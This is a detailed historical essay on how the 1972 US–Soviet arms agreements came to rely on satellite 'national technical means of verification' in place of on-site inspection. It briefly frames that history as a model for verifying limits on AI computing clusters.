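# Non-interference with national technical means of verification: the 1972 arms agreements and their use as a model for AI

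## How arms limits came to be checked from outside a country's borders

National technical means of verification are the satellites, radars, listening posts and other remote sensors that a state operates itself to check whether another state is keeping an agreement. The phrase first appeared in two arms agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972: the ABM Treaty, which limited defenses against ballistic missiles, and the Interim Agreement, which limited launchers for long-range offensive missiles. Both came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in November 1969. Neither gave anyone a right of on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a place where limited weapons might be. Each government would instead watch the other from outside its borders, and each promised not to interfere with the other's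 watching or deliberately hide what the other needed to see.

The two governments adopted this arrangement after failing for more than a decade to agree on inspectors. Some writers on AI now study that failure. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recommends studying it to anyone who designs verifiable limits on advanced AI, since a large computing cluster is also a visible industrial site containing secrets its owner wants to keep from inspectors.

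### Monitoring, verification and compliance

A government that accepts a limit on its own weapons wants to know that the other side is keeping to it too, and verification is how it finds out. Nobody can prove that a country the size of the Soviet Union hides nothing, so a workable system tries to expose cheating that is large enough to matter while there is still time to respond. The risk of exposure also discourages countries from cheating.

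Monitoring means collecting evidence, such as a photograph of a construction site, a recording of a radio signal or a seismogram. Judging compliance is a separate, later step. If a satellite photograph shows a new concrete-lined shaft near a missile base, photo-interpreters can estimate its size and say what it resembles. Officials must then decide whether the agreement forbids it, and political leaders must decide whether to protest. Under the 1972 agreements, questions about compliance went to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that met in private.

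Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley explains that instruments have detection limits and measurable rates of false alarm, and that even with better cameras, political actors must decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate. Daley also adopts the argument of the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that the access one side needs to confirm compliance can also reveal the other side's weaknesses, which it could exploit in a later war. For example, an inspector on the way to a suspected bomb test may pass an air-defense site.

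### The quarrel over inspections

This suspicion worked against inspection proposals from early on. In August 1957 the United States, Canada, France and Britain proposed that the United Nations inspect spacecraft to make sure they served only peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union rejected such early Western proposals. *Reconnaissance Satellites*, a 1967 law-journal article by Soraghan, reports that Moscow saw them as a thinly disguised attempt to ban Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) while American bombers stayed at their bases in Europe.

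The longest argument was over nuclear tests. From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on testing while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. The difficulty was underground tests, which seismologists could not always tell from earthquakes. The Western governments therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, and the parties argued about how many inspections to allow each year.

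The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often said that three inspections were enough and that more would amount to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a digest of its papers on arms control in the Kennedy years. But late in 1961 Soviet negotiators refused any inspections until there was general disarmament, and during 1962 the US Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, thought it useless to haggle over a number while the Soviets would accept none. Then on 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy that he was ready to accept an American offer of two to four. The Americans maintained that they had made no such offer. Their negotiator, Arthur Dean, recalled mentioning eight to ten in an informal conversation with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, with no interpreter present.

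Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that eight to ten inspections was already a large concession, since the United States had previously insisted on twelve to twenty. Khrushchev answered on 7 January that he still considered inspection unnecessary and would consent to two or three only for the sake of agreement. By April the Western figure had fallen to seven. In a joint letter, which the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963) gives in full, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". They also conceded that it reflected two different lines of reasoning. The West wanted enough inspections to resolve doubtful tremors, whereas Khrushchev regarded any inspection as a political concession.

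The two sides disagreed about more than the number of inspections. Khrushchev wanted to confine inspectors to earthquake zones. Kennedy replied that an unexplained tremor in a place without earthquakes would be the most suspicious kind. To address Soviet fears of espionage, the Americans offered to accept any reasonable security measures during the inspectors' journey, as long as the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. Moscow wanted to agree on the number first and thought the rest would follow easily, while London and Washington wanted to settle most of the procedures first. Khrushchev also offered three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil, the "black boxes" that Soviet and American scientists had discussed at a conference in September 1962. Kennedy objected that all three would be outside the most active earthquake zones and so could do little to confirm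 that a tremor was an earthquake.

When the final round of talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three on-site inspections a year. The negotiators turned at once to a narrower treaty, which they signed on 5 August. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Daley observes that neither the Soviet figure of three inspections nor the American figure of seven came from a seismic expert, and that the treaty left out exactly the category of test that required intrusive checks. The United States could watch for the forbidden tests from a distance, in part with its Vela satellites, which were built to detect the flash of a nuclear explosion. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history based on declassified files, calls them in effect the first satellites used to verify a treaty.

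### Aircraft, then satellites

By then the United States had years of experience in observing the Soviet Union without its permission. Its first good tool for this was the U-2, an aircraft that took detailed photographs from very high over Soviet territory. On 1 May 1960 Soviet air defenses shot one down. The flights violated international law, which gives states sovereignty over the air above their land, and they ended after the shootdown.

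At a summit in Paris that month, Khrushchev demanded an apology. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, remarked that Soviet satellites crossed France every day without his permission and that he made no fuss. Khrushchev replied that he cared only about craft with a man inside. President Dwight Eisenhower noted this down as "most interesting", according to an account in War on the Rocks.

Three months later, as the CIA's *CORONA* (1995) recounts, the United States recovered its first film from a CORONA photographic satellite. CORONA's pictures stayed secret until President Bill Clinton ordered their release in 1995. Each satellite exposed its film in orbit and dropped it back to Earth in a capsule. The early satellites stayed up for about a day, and several more days could pass before an interpreter in Washington saw a picture.

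What the interpreter could see depended on ground resolution, roughly the size of the smallest pattern that the camera can separate on the ground. Soraghan sets out the relation. If *h* is the satellite's height in feet, *F* the focal length of the lens in feet and *R* the number of lines per millimeter that the film can resolve, then

ground resolution in feet = *h* ÷ (300 × *F* × *R*).

A satellite camera 150 miles up, with a one-foot focal length and film that resolves 40 lines per millimeter, has a ground resolution of 66 feet. A four-foot focal length improves this to about 17 feet, but the same piece of film then covers much less ground. Identifying an object requires a resolution about five times finer than detecting it, so there was a case for two kinds of satellite, one to find things and one to look at them closely.

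*Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David 2016) reports that CORONA, the satellite program used to find Soviet missile sites, flew eleven broad search missions in 1963. Nine returned film, with a best resolution of ten feet. CORONA had already had a political effect in 1961, when Americans were still arguing over a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. By then it had found four working ICBM complexes. Although it had yet to photograph large parts of the Soviet Union, analysts used this evidence to cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, compared with the 63 ICBMs the United States had in place.

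GAMBIT, first launched in 1963, photographed a small number of chosen targets in detail. Its best resolution was two feet, enough for analysts to estimate the range of a missile or the load of a bomber. HEXAGON, which entered service in 1971, was supposed to cover areas as wide as CORONA's in GAMBIT's detail. Richard Nixon's administration had canceled it in the spring of 1969 to save money. Roland Inlow, an intelligence official who had helped to plan for SALT, then wrote a series of papers showing that the American proposals for the talks assumed HEXAGON's search photography would be available. Nixon restored HEXAGON and canceled a manned reconnaissance station instead.

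A treaty that froze the number of missile sites would depend on establishing that no new ones had been built, which is harder than finding a site that exists. In 1968, a US intelligence report stated flatly that "No new ICBM complexes have been established in the USSR" during the past year. According to a CIA history quoted in The Space Review, the analysts were willing to write this because they were confident that if an ICBM had been there, CORONA photographs would have shown it.

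The statement covered only complexes, though, and existing ones could grow. By David's count, the Soviet Union had 896 ICBMs deployed in late 1968 and was building more silos, the underground shafts from which such missiles are launched. The CIA's *Evaluations of Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment 23rd Revision* reports no new complexes beyond the 25 already known, but additional silos under construction inside them. In the year to March 1970, according to a CIA memorandum (1970), satellites identified 215 new ICBM silos at existing complexes, and CORONA alone accounted for 169. Another 65 silos for the SS-11, one of the main Soviet ICBMs, were found at two former shorter-range missile sites, where a count of ICBM complexes alone would have missed them.

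By 1972 the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, regarded the photographic satellite as "the primary means of verification for SALT". People at the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran the satellites, were less confident. During the talks, one of its officers wrote of a need to "temper the optimism" about what its systems could do.

### Whether a state may spy from orbit

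Khrushchev's remark in Paris did not become Soviet policy. In Geneva in June 1962, the Soviet delegation gave the legal subcommittee of the UN's committee on outer space a draft declaration of principles, which Kolosov (1997), a Russian professor of international law, dates to 6 June. Point 8 described the use of satellites to collect intelligence on foreign territory as "incompatible with the objectives of mankind in its conquest of outer space" (United Nations, *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session*, 1962). A companion draft on the rescue of astronauts would have let a state keep any fallen spacecraft found to carry spying equipment. The subcommittee agreed on nothing, and on 10 September the Soviet delegate submitted both drafts to the full committee, according to that committee's report to the United Nations General Assembly.

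In *NSC Action 2454*, an early-1960s National Security Council legal paper put online in 2019, U.S. officials argued that anyone may observe a country from a ship on the high seas, and that the same is true of outer space, which no state can claim. They added that nobody had objected to photographs from manned space flights or from the Tiros weather satellites. Soviet lawyers rejected the analogy. As Soraghan reconstructs their view, the observer's position did not matter because a state's sovereignty extended to whatever it chose to keep secret. Soraghan thought this doctrine unlikely to be accepted, and noted that the Soviet Union, like other states, observed foreign coasts from the sea.

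A strategic disagreement underlay the legal question. Khrushchev argued that only a country planning to strike first would want to know where missile bases were, so that it could destroy them. The Americans answered that a government that can count its rival's weapons has less reason to arm against weapons that don't exist. Both arguments can apply to the same photograph. Soraghan agreed with the Americans, partly because pictures that show where missiles are also show how many there are.

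The end of the Soviet campaign for an explicit ban can be dated fairly firmly to 1963. The Soviet draft still contained the clause, renumbered as point 9, at the subcommittee's session in April and May. In September the Soviet jurist E. Korovin repeated in print that espionage from space was illegal, but Soraghan found no such claim after that. On 13 December the General Assembly adopted a Declaration of Legal Principles for outer space, by a unanimous vote according to the State Department record. The declaration used much of the Soviet draft but left out the clause on intelligence.

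Soviet governments still did not accept that spying from space was lawful. In *Fall 1965 Meeting of the Legal Subcommittee*, a report to superiors, the US Air Force lawyer Hand (1965) warned that the Soviet bloc had given up the wording but kept the position. Its delegates now relied on the declaration's general language about international law and the interests of mankind. For example, the Soviet draft on rescue promised to return only spacecraft launched "in accordance with" the declaration, which left room to argue that a spy satellite was not. Hand feared that the bloc, the neutral countries and the new states might still join to pass a resolution against observation satellites.

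It is unclear why Moscow stopped making the explicit demand. Soraghan thought it equally possible that the Soviet Union was preparing a legal case for its own future military uses of space or that it had come to value its own reconnaissance satellites enough to give up its objections. The second explanation is consistent with the number of reported Soviet reconnaissance satellites launched, which rose from three in 1962 to eight in 1963 and thirteen in 1964. Shortly before he fell from power in October 1964, Khrushchev was boasting that these satellites constantly photographed American military sites. When SALT opened, both governments relied on satellite reconnaissance, but neither discussed it in public and the Soviet Union had never called it legal, so their negotiators had to find words to protect it.

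### What the two agreements limited

The ABM Treaty restricted anti-ballistic missile systems, which consist of interceptor missiles and their launchers and radars. In Article I, each party agreed not to build a defense of its whole territory or a base for one (text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). Each could have two deployment areas, one around its capital and one at an ICBM complex, with up to 100 launchers apiece and specified radars. The treaty also banned testing and deploying such systems at sea, in the air and in space. It did not cover defenses against aircraft or shorter-range missiles. It entered into force on 3 October 1972 and had no end date. A 1974 protocol (text in the United Nations treaty collection) reduced the deployment areas to one each. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 13 December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002, according to the Atomic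 Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

The Interim Agreement was a freeze, meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a fuller agreement. Neither could start building new ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. David puts the totals at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, including Soviet silos still under construction. For missiles launched from submarines, a protocol set ceilings of 710 launchers on 44 submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union, and a side that wanted to add launchers at sea had to retire older ones. Both sides could modernize their launchers within certain dimensions. The agreement did not limit bombers, cruise missiles or the number of warheads on each missile. These omissions help explain the unequal totals, because according to the Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the United States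 led in long-range bombers and in warheads.

### Why launchers and not missiles

Missiles do the damage, but analysts cannot count them all from satellite photographs, however many are taken, because missiles spend most of their time indoors. David describes one GAMBIT picture as among the few satellite photographs to show Soviet rockets or missiles outside their storage buildings or on a launch pad.

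A silo does not move, and building one takes a long time and a lot of digging, so a satellite that misses it under cloud one month can photograph it later. CORONA followed the construction of a new type of widely spaced single silo from early 1964. Analysts later worked out from the silos' size that the larger ones were for the heavy SS-9 missile and the smaller ones for the SS-11. Submarines were also visible during construction, and satellites photographed a new class coming out of the yard at Severodvinsk.

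Missile defenses could also be observed from outside the country. Analysts identified the purpose of eight sites under construction around Moscow by matching them to a GAMBIT photograph of a prototype launch site at the Soviet test range of Sary Shagan. The system's large tracking radars were easy to spot, and when operating they could also be detected by their signals. American satellites had been intercepting radar signals since 1960.

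Mobile launchers would have cost far more to monitor. As the US government weighed its options for the talks, the National Reconnaissance Office estimated what each would require. In the worst case, it would have needed six HEXAGON missions a year instead of four, at an extra cost of $96 million. The additional flights would have photographed built-up areas twice every six months to look for ABM launchers that could travel by road.

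Counting launchers was generally a sensible substitute for counting weapons, since a missile in storage is no immediate threat without something to fire it from. But launcher counts did not show how many warheads each missile could carry. In early 1972, before the two leaders signed the agreements, the Soviet Union began testing the SS-17, a missile that could carry several warheads for separate targets and be fired from a modified SS-11 silo. Replacing an SS-11 with an SS-17 added warheads without changing the number of launchers.

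## How negotiators protected satellites without naming them, 1969–1972

When SALT opened in November 1969, the US government did not admit that it had reconnaissance satellites. What officials called the "fact of" question was whether to acknowledge photographing other countries from orbit at all, apart from how well the cameras worked. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, conceded in *Strategic Arms Limitation and Intelligence*, a speech to the National War College in October 1971, that "Everyone knows that this activity is going on".

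Helms gave two reasons for keeping quiet anyway. Some details had to stay hidden from the Soviets for the program to remain fully effective, and the Soviets did not want the subject discussed either. They had launched about three times as many reconnaissance satellites as the United States in 1970, but they refused to agree explicitly to anything that might appear to infringe their territorial sovereignty.

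Both intelligence services preferred not to discuss satellites publicly, but this silence was awkward for an administration that would need votes in Congress. A treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and senators were bound to ask how the United States would know whether the Soviet Union was complying. It would rely mostly on satellites, which officials could not mention in public.

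### Arguments over disclosure

Some officials wanted to use the talks to end the secrecy about the satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which ran them, recorded this attempt in *Impact of SALT Ratification on NRP*, a set of undated talking notes written after April 1970. In September 1968, while Lyndon Johnson was still president, the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency circulated a paper on satellites and disarmament. They proposed to let American delegates speak of "information-gathering satellites" and to establish the principle that neither side would interfere with the other's national means of verification. They also argued for disclosure, starting with a lower classification for the "fact of" satellite reconnaissance.

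The reconnaissance office, the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense blocked the disclosure. In May 1969 a steering committee of the new Nixon administration approved the rest of the paper as guidance for the talks. Delegates could tell their Soviet counterparts that "national means of verification" included information-gathering satellites, but they could not reveal how effective the satellites were. The committee considered satellites the only feasible way to monitor a strategic arms agreement, and still thought it wise to avoid a confrontation over them.

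In July Helms's office added rules on what delegates could reveal about what the United States knew. The delegates were to let the Soviets speak first about Soviet weapons, and to mention only intelligence that the Soviets certainly knew the Americans had, such as photographs of military parades. The Soviet government was even more secretive, including toward its own negotiators. Helms recalled that when the chief American delegate, Gerard Smith, gave some details about Soviet ICBMs, the Soviet delegates raised their eyebrows and took notes. Several later admitted that only a few of them had access to facts about Soviet weapons that the whole American delegation knew.

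### NASA's open satellite

NASA proposed another solution. In mid-May 1969 its administrator, Thomas Paine, sent a top-secret letter to the secretaries of state and defense and the heads of the CIA and the arms control agency. According to The Space Review, which draws on declassified papers of the reconnaissance office, Paine enclosed a plan for an open satellite system solely to verify that the United States and the Soviet Union were keeping a treaty.

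NASA argued that using spy satellites for verification risked exposing them. With an open system, neither government would have to disclose that its secret satellites existed, let alone what they could do, and both could claim to be using space for peaceful purposes. The open system could also give the United States the basis it would need for a public accusation if a secret satellite discovered a violation.

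The administration did not accept the plan. The surviving objections come from the reconnaissance office, whose officials wrote in their talking notes that they did not want ratification "solved" by a "white" satellite for public consumption. When NASA asked to reopen the question, the officials said that the idea had once had merit but that an early agreement between the two sides would leave no time to develop the satellite.

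The plan had two problems more serious than time. An open satellite good enough to prove a violation would have shown the world roughly what an American camera could see, which Helms's guidance was meant to keep uncertain. The plan would also have required the Soviet government to accept openly that a foreign satellite could photograph its territory. By Helms's account, this was the one thing Moscow would not do, so NASA had solved only the American half of the secrecy problem.

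The administration therefore turned to private briefings instead. In February 1970, William Hancock circulated a draft letter to Helms from Smith, who also headed the arms control agency (Hancock 1970, *Briefing Congress on National Means of Verifying SALT*). Smith wanted two versions of a briefing on American monitoring, a general one for the members and staff of the relevant committees and a fuller one for a short list of senior legislators. He expected "very pointed questioning" at hearings and asked Helms how officials should handle it. For ratification, the reconnaissance office planned to find out how much Congress and the NATO allies had already heard, and then to see whether key members would keep the discussion low-key and closed to the press.

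### Satellites that resembled weapons tests

The agreement itself could also have restricted the satellites. In the fall of 1969 American planners were considering a ban on testing MIRVs, multiple warheads that separate from a single missile and fly to different targets. One way to enforce such a ban from outside a country was to forbid releasing multiple objects in space. But American photographic satellites also released multiple objects when they dropped their film capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT then carried two capsules each, and HEXAGON would carry four.

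Colonel Lew Allen of the reconnaissance office looked for a definition that would cover warheads but not film capsules. Drag was not a reliable test, although it seemed promising. Air resistance slows a film capsule high in the atmosphere, whereas a warhead usually keeps most of its speed, but a country could test a warhead with almost any drag and weight. Propulsion did not distinguish them either, because film capsules had small rocket motors, as MIRV systems would. Allen reported on 6 October that no observable feature was distinctive enough for a verifiable ban.

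A day later a colleague, Captain John Meceda, pointed out a related problem. The United States knew how Soviet reconnaissance satellites normally behaved and could challenge any change, such as an increase in the number of capsules. But if a change was grounds for a challenge, the Soviets could challenge the United States as soon as the first HEXAGON flew.

The 1972 agreements did not limit MIRVs, and this technical difficulty was only one reason. In an interview with the Boston broadcaster WGBH in the 1980s, Smith recalled pressing Nixon several times for a MIRV ban. Nixon finally authorized a proposal with conditions that included on-site inspection. Smith took these conditions as a sign that Nixon was not committed to a ban.

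### An understanding, and a scare

At the formal SALT sessions, each side read out a paper, which took up to half an hour with translation. The delegates then broke up into private conversations, where Smith talked with the chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov. The satellites came up mainly in these private exchanges. Even the reconnaissance office was unsure what the delegates were protecting. When Major Gordon Bass met the delegation's military staff in September 1970, one of the things the office wanted to learn from them was the definition of "national means of verification" (*Debriefing on Vienna SALT Talks*, 1970).

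By the time the third round ended in Helsinki on 18 December 1970, the later clauses had taken shape in outline. An officer's report for the National Reconnaissance Office on a debriefing the following month describes an implied "understanding" that neither side would interfere with the other's national means, and a second one against deliberate concealment "which deviates from established practices of construction and building". The exception for existing practices was therefore part of the implied understandings at least seventeen months before the signing.

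The Soviets had told the Americans privately that they wanted to keep satellite reconnaissance viable, and the Americans believed them. Defense Department lawyers checked the Soviet proposal for language that might start a dispute about national sovereignty and found none.

In October 1970 the Soviet Union carried out a series of anti-satellite tests with three spacecraft, Cosmos 373, 374 and 375, and word of them leaked to the press. In November a rocket malfunction left the first American satellite of a new missile-warning series in the wrong orbit, and some of that news leaked too. The Space Review suggests that the two events together led to reports in the French press that someone had interfered with an American satellite. The reconnaissance office had no indication that anyone had interfered with any of its satellites.

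The reports still worried the allies, who had not taken part in the talks and took little comfort from an implied understanding between the two delegations. When members of the American delegation briefed the NATO Council in Brussels in February 1971, Soviet anti-satellite weapons came up, as did a concern that the SALT agreement might contain no specific clause on non-interference.

The reconnaissance office reacted mainly to the discussion of satellites in an international forum. Its deputy director, F. Robert Naka (1971), observed that non-interference had become a key element of both the formal and the informal closed talks. He wanted the CIA to remind the State Department's NATO and SALT staff, before the next round, of the policy on discussing satellite reconnaissance. In May, after the CIA's Carl Duckett replied, the office concluded that the matter was under control. A clause that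 mentioned only "national technical means" could satisfy both the allies, who wanted a written promise to protect the satellites, and the office, which wanted people to stop talking about them.

The origin of the phrase "national technical means" is less clear. The American papers of 1968 and 1969 use "national means". A later history by the National Reconnaissance Office credits the Soviets with adding "technical", which it describes as a word that "could mean so little or so much". But the same history wrongly places the phrase in the 1963 test-ban treaty, so its attribution to the Soviets is not very secure.

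### The dispute over current practices

Helms told the War College in October 1971 that such language would leave "no misunderstanding between Washington and Moscow about what is meant". He was probably right about the meaning, since both governments knew that the phrase referred to satellites. But they had not agreed that satellite photography was lawful.

By early 1972 that gap mattered because the draft treaty tied non-interference to international law. The first paragraph of Article XII required each side to use its national technical means "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law", and the promise of non-interference protected only means used in that manner. A government that considered satellite photography illegal could argue that the promise did not cover such photography.

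Major Harold Coyle followed SALT for the National Reconnaissance Office. In the office's *A Relevant Issue for SALT VII, Helsinki* (1972), dated 16 March, he wrote that negotiators had not specifically discussed what national means consisted of or which principles of international law were generally recognized. Almost three years had passed since the guidance that allowed delegates to mention satellites.

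The Americans had planned to close the gap by reading a unilateral "interpretive statement" into the negotiating record. It repeated the first paragraph and added that this obligation "will not require changes from current operating practices and procedures" in the use of national technical means. This implied that whatever the United States was already doing was lawful. Soviet delegates at the working level had agreed to say nothing in response. If the issue ever arose, American lawyers could then have argued that the Soviet Union had heard the claim and had not objected.

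On 2 February, two days before the Vienna round ended, the Soviets changed their minds. If the Americans made the statement, the Soviets would reply that Article XII was adequate and that each side should use its national means in accordance with international law. They would add that if the United States was using its means legally, the paragraph needed no clarification. Although the reply contained no accusation, the "if" would have left the legality of American satellites open in the record that the Americans had meant to use to settle it.

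Washington was divided over what to do next:

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted both sides to agree on a statement that current practices were legal. They would accept a unilateral American statement as long as the Soviets stayed silent.
- The Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted a formal American statement of legality for the record. Coyle mentions no condition about Soviet silence.
- The State Department, the CIA and the arms control agency wanted no formal statement on legality. If the government made one anyway, they wanted it to cover the Interim Agreement as well as the ABM Treaty.

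Coyle listed these positions without the arguments behind them, but the fear on the military side is fairly plain. Coyle reported speculation that, without a statement, the Soviets might someday challenge the satellites or the American ground stations in third countries. Those stations, spread around the edge of the Soviet Union, picked up radio signals from Soviet missile tests. The Chiefs and the secretary's office also liked formality in general. In *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, a memo to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) reported that both wanted the two sides to initial every interpretation of the agreements, while others thought reading one out at a plenary session was enough.

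The other three agencies' motives require more inference. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Satellite Contingency Planning* (1971), an internal memo from the previous May, warned that a defensive reaction to suspected Soviet action would suggest "tacit acknowledgement" that the United States might lack a full legal right to cross Soviet borders in space. The agencies may have had a similar worry, since asking the other side to confirm a right can also suggest doubt about it, especially when that side has promised not to confirm it. The CIA had a further reason for caution, because formally defending current practices invites questions about what they are.

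Nixon sided with State, the CIA and the arms control agency, and ordered the delegates to drop the planned statement. The order is one line in an annex to his instructions for the last round, *Instructions for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks at Helsinki (SALT VII)*, which General Alexander Haig sent out on 23 March 1972. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 158* prints the document. Nixon gave no reason. The Soviet change of position had already removed the silence on which the Chiefs' fallback depended. The delegation also had larger matters to settle in Helsinki, including whether the freeze would cover submarine missiles.

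The same annex applied the preferred method to satellites that warn of missile launches. The draft treaty would ban missile-defense components in space, and a suspicious reader might think the ban covered these satellites. Nixon told the delegates to explain that it did not if the Soviets raised the issue, but he did not instruct them to raise it themselves.

The final text exempts the current practices of the country under observation, which need not change how it builds or overhauls its weapons. The Americans had wanted a similar sentence for the observer's current practices but did not get one, even as a unilateral footnote.

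### How much the satellites could verify

The reconnaissance office blamed other agencies for the excessive confidence in its satellites. In February 1971 Coyle complained to Naka that those agencies had been speaking for the office about what the satellites could do. The office asked for a formal consulting role in the working group that prepared the American positions.

The office had estimated the cost of this work in October 1969. Its worst case required the extra HEXAGON flights, at $96 million, and two extra GAMBIT missions a year, at $48 million, to photograph naval targets every two months. The office also expected to launch three to six small satellites a year, instead of two, to monitor the radars of Soviet missile defenses, for another $8 million to $28 million. These items total $152 million to $172 million, excluding the additional film processing and the upgrades to the ground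 stations that controlled the satellites. The costs of two new types of high-orbit listening satellite remain classified.

None of this expansion took place. In April 1972 the office reported that it had run computer simulations of its missions through 1975, assuming no increase in launches. It found that coverage of targets unrelated to the treaties might suffer in some circumstances. Launches then fell. The United States flew three HEXAGONs a year in 1972 and 1973 and two a year in 1974 and 1975, compared with the four a year in the 1969 plan. The Space Review concludes that the satellites had improved enough for the office to verify the treaty with fewer of them. Launch totals are only a rough guide to coverage, but the fall suggests that the worst case had overestimated how many satellites the office would need.

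The doubts about what a satellite could recognize were better founded, and Helms shared some of them. He told the War College that the United States could count silos, launch pads and aircraft, but not the warheads on a missile. American intelligence could detect a mobile ICBM program but estimate its size only roughly, and it might need a year or so to catch a forbidden one. Helms concluded that a complete ban on mobile missiles was easier to verify than a numerical limit, because uncertainty in the count would always leave room for argument under a limit. If mobile missiles were banned, hiding a few would hardly be worth the risk to the whole agreement, and American intelligence would detect a large force.

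Missile defense presented a subtler problem because the Soviet Union had a large air-defense missile, the SA-5, that some Americans feared could be upgraded to shoot down ballistic missiles. In June 1970, a Soviet official at the talks confirmed CIA analysts' belief that an upgrade would mean replacing nearly every component. The United States nonetheless attached a unilateral statement to the treaty. It listed the kinds of test that would show an air-defense system was being used "in an ABM mode", such as a trial of an air-defense radar against an incoming missile warhead.

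In August 1972 Allen, by then a general in charge of the office's satellite development in Los Angeles, wrote that this statement amounted to national policy and carried "a firm obligation to provide the necessary intelligence". That intelligence would be hard to get because the Soviets would, by definition, conceal such a program. Their operational air-defense missiles also often flew without sending radio signals to the ground, so the Americans could not protest the absence of signals. According to the National Reconnaissance Office, which has released part of the memo, Allen thought that analysts would also need to know the precise position of any new radar at the Sary Shagan test range to match its signals to photographs.

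Negotiators had written down a standard of evidence before anyone had established that the satellites could meet it. Allen's point therefore holds even though the office had its own reasons to lower expectations. It would take much of the blame for a missed violation, and it got no extra money for the treaty work.

### What each side gained

The United States got a written Soviet promise not to interfere with its satellites, without publicly admitting that the satellites existed. In exchange, it gave up on sending inspectors. Officials differed on how large a sacrifice this was. Smith told WGBH that he would choose satellite intelligence over a reasonable amount of on-site inspection "in all cases". Helms had called a right to visit any suspect facility "clearly the preferred way". The two views are compatible, because the Soviets had never offered anything like the right Helms had in mind.

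The Soviet Union got the same promise for its own satellites, kept foreign inspectors out, and avoided any explicit statement that foreign satellites could lawfully photograph its territory. It probably needed satellites to check compliance less than the Americans did. Smith observed that Soviet analysts could read about American weapons in budget hearings and trade magazines, while the Soviet government published nothing it did not want foreigners to see. The Soviet Union therefore probably wanted to protect reconnaissance satellites more for their general military value than for their role in the treaty. This made the promise more durable from the American point of view, because Moscow would have had a reason to respect it even if it cared little about verification.

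Much of the evidence for Soviet intentions consists of American reports of private conversations. William Van Cleave, a Pentagon adviser to the delegation until 1971, told a Senate subcommittee in July 1972 that these reports were "highly interpretive and subjective" and that Americans read any hint of Soviet agreement too hopefully. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *International Negotiation* (1973). Smith claimed the reports were more reliable than that. He had insisted on American interpreters, who sometimes took eight hours to prepare a single reporting telegram.

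The events of 1970 to 1972 are a partial test of how well private signals predicted Soviet positions. The signals were a fair guide to what the Soviets would sign, but a poor guide to whether they would let the Americans define its meaning. The implied understandings of December 1970 on interference and concealment both became treaty text. In early 1972 the Soviets also hinted, in informal meetings with the American delegate Raymond Garthoff, that they would accept the two missile-defense areas per side that the leaders agreed to in May. But the working-level promise to stay silent about the interpretive statement collapsed, presumably as soon as more senior people in Moscow saw it.

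The secrecy continued after the agreements were signed. At a June 1972 meeting of the Verification Panel, the interagency group under Kissinger that oversaw the American side of the talks, officials discussed how many of their unilateral interpretations to send to Congress. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, Smith argues against sending a large number because the more Congress heard, the more it would want to know. Secrecy also made the new promise of non-interference awkward to enforce. When a Soviet missile-defense radar near Moscow later illuminated an American listening satellite, the State Department wanted to protest against possible interference. The reconnaissance office objected because a protest would have revealed that the satellite had recorded the radar.

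## What the 1972 clauses require and what they leave open

The promises about monitoring are three short paragraphs that appear as Article XII of the ABM Treaty and, with only the name of the agreement changed, as Article V of the Interim Agreement. The first covers the use of national technical means, the second interference and the third concealment. All three carry conditions, most of which the two governments left undefined.

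### Which means have protection

Neither article lists any national technical means or uses the word "satellite". The State Department (1972) was a little more open in a letter that explained the treaty to Nixon and recommended that he send it to the Senate. It gave interfering with "a satellite in orbit used for verification of the Treaty" as its example of what was forbidden, but it did not say that the United States had such a satellite.

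The term also covers equipment on the ground. In the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972), both governments accepted a limit on large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and could help to guide missile defenses. Neither side could deploy a radar whose "potential", its average emitted power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters, exceeded three million. The exceptions included radars used as national technical means, so a government could defend a doubtful radar by calling it verification equipment. In 1975 the Soviets suggested that an American radar under construction on Shemya Island, Alaska, was a forbidden missile-defense radar. American officials said it was for verification, space tracking and early warning, according to a report printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance*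 (1979).

The clauses require protected means to respect "generally recognized principles of international law", a condition that had divided Washington in early 1972. It plainly excluded spy flights like those of the U-2 but left satellites in doubt. States had never agreed where airspace ends and outer space begins, as Harris points out in *Breakout*, a draft written at the Rand Corporation in about 1976 for the arms control agency. The Soviets also continued to distinguish peaceful observation from espionage.

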